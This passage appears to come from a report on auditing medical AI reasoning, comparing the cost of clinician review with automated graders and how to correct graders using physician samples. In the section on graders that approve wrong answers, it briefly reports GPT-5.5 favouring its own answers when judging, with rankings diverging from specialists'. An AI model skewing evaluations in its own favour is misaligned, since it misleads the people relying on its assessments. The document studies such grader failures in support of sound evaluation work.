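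Suppose two clinicians review each of 200 traces, at 30 minutes per trace, and a third reviews the traces on which they disagree. If that happens for 22% of traces, the total is

200 × 0.5 × (2 + 0.22) = 222 hours

At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the review would cost $22,200.

The 22% is close to the share of judgements on which HealthBench's physicians disagreed and the share of decisions that ClinTraj's rules sent to a senior physician. Those shares are for single judgements, though, and a trace contains several. If a trace has five decisions and reviewers independently disagree on 22% of them, 71% of traces will have at least one disputed decision. The third clinician would have to open 142 traces instead of 44, raising the total to 271 hours. The real figures should fall between the two estimates, because disputes tend to cluster in difficult cases.

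Neither total includes preparation. Having three physicians check the 200 answer keys would add 42 hours at the pace of the Med-Gemini relabelling. Decision lists and practice rounds take additional time.

Organisers who can't afford 222 hours have several cheaper designs to choose from.

| Design | Clinician hours | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, and a third for disputes | 222 | |
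| One clinician | 100 | Confirmation of errors, and any measure of agreement |
| One clinician, with a full review of 50 of the traces | 131 | Confirmation of errors in the other 150 |
| Automated grader first, then a full review of 80 flagged and 30 unflagged traces | 122 | Any reading by a clinician of the other 90 |

Reviewing each trace only once saves time, but false alarms can make the results unreliable. A clinician who wrongly marks 5% of sound steps will mark at least one step in 40% of ten-step traces that contain no errors. To estimate how often a model's reasoning is unsound, organisers with only 100 hours should therefore put 90 random traces through the full review process rather than review 200 once each. Single review makes more sense when the aim is to collect possible errors for others to check.

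The third design measures how often clinicians disagree, so readers can judge how far to trust the unconfirmed marks. Triage, the last design, has clinicians read the traces most likely to contain errors. They will miss any dangerous step in the 90 unread traces, so triage is better for estimating the error rate than for finding every serious error.

### What physician review adds to a grader

Zheng and colleagues measured one benefit of physician review by training two versions of an automated grader to label each step of a trace as sound or faulty. Both versions started from Qwen3-8B and used the same 6,870 MedPRMBench questions, each with one sound trace and one that contained planted errors. They trained one version on labels that physicians had reviewed and the other on labels that the software had assigned. The results are averages over three training runs.

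| | Automatic labels | Physician-reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps caught | 70.1% | 76.7% |
| Sound steps accepted, in traces with planted errors | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Entirely sound traces with at least one false alarm | 5.6% | 2.1% |

Physician review raised the share of faulty steps caught by 6.55 percentage points and cut false alarms on sound traces by more than half. The drop in false alarms matters more in practice because most traces from a strong model are sound.

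The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reviewed labels somewhat, because physicians had reviewed the test labels under the same procedure, and the version trained on reviewed labels had also learned that procedure's conventions. The result is also about training graders, so it doesn't show how many more errors physicians would find in an audit that had relied on software.

Reading 6,870 questions twice to make this improvement would take 2,290 hours, even at ten minutes per reading. A developer who plans to grade millions of steps could justify that time, but the organisers of a single audit of 200 traces could not.

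### Grading against expert-written reasoning

Reasoning is easier to grade automatically if experts have already written down what it should contain. For MedThink-Bench, two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and a third settled any disagreements. For each expert step, GPT-4o-mini is given the question, the model's whole trace and that step, and answers yes or no to whether the trace supports the step. The score is the share of expert steps marked yes, so four out of five gives 0.8.

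Zhou and colleagues also ran the same grader without the experts' steps, so it had to estimate how many steps the question required and how many of them the trace covered. They compared both sets of scores with medical experts' scores for twelve models.

| | With expert steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts' scores, by model | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with the experts' ranking of the models (1 = identical, 0 = unrelated) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
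| Average scores of the twelve models | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The experts' average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Without the reference, the grader gave every model a high score and barely distinguished between them.

With the reference, grading took 51.8 minutes, or 1.4% of the experts' time, and cost $0.80 in fees. That excludes the time spent writing the reference steps, which Zhou and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. If two physicians each spent 20 minutes on every question, writing the steps would take 333 hours. The grader saves about 61 hours per model, so the method would start to save time overall with the sixth model. It suits a benchmark that many developers will use for years, but clinicians auditing one model once might as well read the traces.

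The grader still makes mistakes. Experts did not credit 15% of the steps it credited, and it missed 16% of the steps they credited. In one case it credited a tentative idea that was rejected later in the trace. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Larger models scored Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning at 0.52 to 0.55, whereas three small Llama models scored it at 0.70 to 0.89.

Neither the experts nor the grader subtracts points for false steps, so the high correlation between their scores doesn't show that the grader would notice a dose ten times too high. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't assess potential harm.

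### Grading without a reference

Most audits have no expert-written reasoning to compare against, so the grader has to judge each step from its own medical knowledge. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on this task and scored each one by averaging two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising sound ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1, at 75.4%. It caught 79.0% of the faulty steps but accepted only 74.3% of the sound ones, wrongly flagging about a quarter of them.

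About a third of the steps in the altered traces were faulty. The share would be far lower in a strong model's traces, so most flags would be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 steps were faulty, a grader with GPT-5.4's rates would catch about 40 of them but also flag 244 sound steps, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

QwQ-32B made the opposite mistake. It caught 85.7% of the faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the sound ones, so it flagged most steps, sound or faulty. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, made the same mistake to a worse degree, accepting 96.4% of the sound steps but catching only 9.7% of the faulty ones. Organisers should therefore ask for both rates before they choose a grader.

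Repeating the grading hardly helps. On a subset of 800 questions, Zheng and colleagues had four leading models judge each trace five times. Combining the verdicts changed no model's score by more than 0.87 points. A model that misjudges a step once will usually misjudge it again. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5.4, but organisers would need to test them the same way.

The grader that Zheng and colleagues trained scored 86.6%. In their main run, it caught 75.7% of the faulty steps and accepted 95.2% of the sound ones. Its success depended heavily on the type of error.

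| Type of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 97.5% |
| Fabricated finding | 86.4% |
| Missed safety check | 68.8% |
| Claim that contradicts medical evidence | 67.2% |
| Skipped prerequisite | 53.4% |

The grader failed to flag nearly a third of the missing safety checks, such as not considering a drug interaction, and almost half of the skipped prerequisites, such as giving contrast dye without checking the kidneys. Both are omissions, which human reviewers also have trouble catching. More examples help, because keeping the traces with safety errors in the training set, instead of replacing them with similar traces, raised the share of those errors caught by 20 points. False alarms on sound traces also rose, by 1.6 points.

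In another test, with more worrying results, Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with one about a different patient and left the trace unchanged. Many steps that had been sound should no longer have made sense, yet the trained grader changed its verdict on only about 3% of steps. For the missed safety checks, it gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. Its verdicts seem to depend mostly on how a step is worded and little on the patient. This may be partly because planted errors have a recognisable style. A simple word-counting program given one step at a time, without the question or other steps, scored 67.6% on a matched set of steps, higher than many of the prompted models scored on the full test.

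Errors that models make on their own may lack such clues. The trained grader caught 81.3% of the errors planted in expert-written reasoning and 69.1% of those planted in model-written reasoning, which is the kind an audit reviews.

### When graders approve wrong answers

Ajmal M. and colleagues tested graders on 142 responses that their clinicians had given very low scores. Each grader received the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini still passed 47.9% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, passed every response that it scored. In one case, the reasoning trace contained clues to a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but the final answer was a blockage further down, in the duodenum. The automated graders gave full marks for the diagnosis, while the clinicians gave none.

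All four graders in that test were small or old models, and the test included only failed responses, so it can't show how often the graders rejected good ones. Stronger models have other weaknesses. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and leading models compared the same pairs of answers to questions from clinical practice. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which AI system was best but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.20). The models also reported larger differences between answers than the specialists did.

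Agreement between automated graders and experts varies with the subject and the criterion. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o about the correctness of 75% of clinical answers, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. *AI Consilium* describes a comparison of five graders with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best grader matched the clinicians on only some criteria, and combining several graders into a jury brought little improvement. The paper recommends validating a grader separately for each criterion, which is sensible because a grader that recognises clear explanations may still miss dangerous ones.

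### Correcting a grader with a physician sample

An imperfect grader can still help produce a good estimate of the error rate if physicians check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 traces and flags 400. The true error rate may not be 40%, because some flags may be wrong and the grader may have missed some errors. The organisers therefore draw 50 flagged and 50 unflagged traces at random, mix them, and have physicians review them without seeing the grader's verdicts.

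| Grader's verdict | Traces | Reviewed | Errors confirmed | Estimated traces with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 50 | 25 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 260 |

An estimated 26% of the traces are faulty, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 33%. Judging by the same sample, half of the traces the grader flags are faulty, and it finds about 200 of the 260 faulty traces, or 77%.

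Physicians who reviewed only the flagged traces would have arrived at 20% without knowing about the other 60. Unflagged traces usually outnumber flagged ones, so even a low error rate among them can add up to many errors. If a sample of 50 unflagged traces contained no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 36 traces, by the rule of three. Organisers looking for rare, severe errors need a much larger unflagged sample.

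Grading more traces does not remove the need for this correction, because graders often err more in one direction than the other. The keyword scorer in *ClinicalBench* agreed with a physician on only 54.2% of answers. It was too strict in 40% of cases and too lenient in 5%, so its mistakes would not cancel out. ClinTraj's grader also tended to be too strict.

In the example, the grader spared physicians only about 30 reviews, since they could have reached the same precision without it by reviewing about 130 traces drawn at random from the 1,000. A better grader would have saved far more work. If physicians had confirmed errors in 45 of the 50 flagged traces and found errors in only one of the 50 unflagged traces they reviewed, matching that precision without the grader would have required a random sample of about 380.

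The correction applies only to the model, type of case and grader version in the physicians' sample. If a grader is more lenient with traces that resemble its own, using one correction for all models will favour some of them, so comparing models requires a separate sample for each. Any mistakes the physicians make also affect the estimate, so each of the 100 traces needs the same independent review as in an ordinary audit, which takes 111 hours at 1.11 hours per trace.

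### Which judgements should stay with physicians

Graders do best when the answer is in the text and needs little medical judgement. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses and next steps from responses, found a diagnosis's position in a list, and judged whether a clinician's argument had changed the model's final diagnosis. When a clinician checked its output, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96 on each task. An audit could also use a grader to assign steps to decisions, find contradictions between a trace and its final answer, and check arithmetic.

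Physicians should write the reference answers and decision lists, because every automated comparison depends on them. They should also judge whether an unusual decision is defensible and how much harm an error could cause. They should judge missed safety checks too, at least until an automated grader's verdicts have been shown to depend on the patient. When clinicians disagree, another clinician should settle the dispute, not an automated grader.

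Graders can still help with these judgements as an extra check. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-5 found real errors that human annotators had missed. A physician who looks at the grader's additional flags only after finishing their own review may catch errors that colleagues overlooked.

A grader would be more useful if it could also set aside the cases it can't judge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether graders detect when they lack a sufficient basis for a verdict. Organisers can test this by removing a decisive fact, such as the patient's kidney function, from some cases and counting how often the grader still approves the dose.

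The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the main use of graders as routine monitoring and repeated improvement, at volumes too large for experts to read. If a hospital's supplier updates a model every few months, a grader could score thousands of traces from each new version within a day. Physicians would then review a new sample of flagged and unflagged traces, because a grader that caught most of the old version's errors may miss the new version's.
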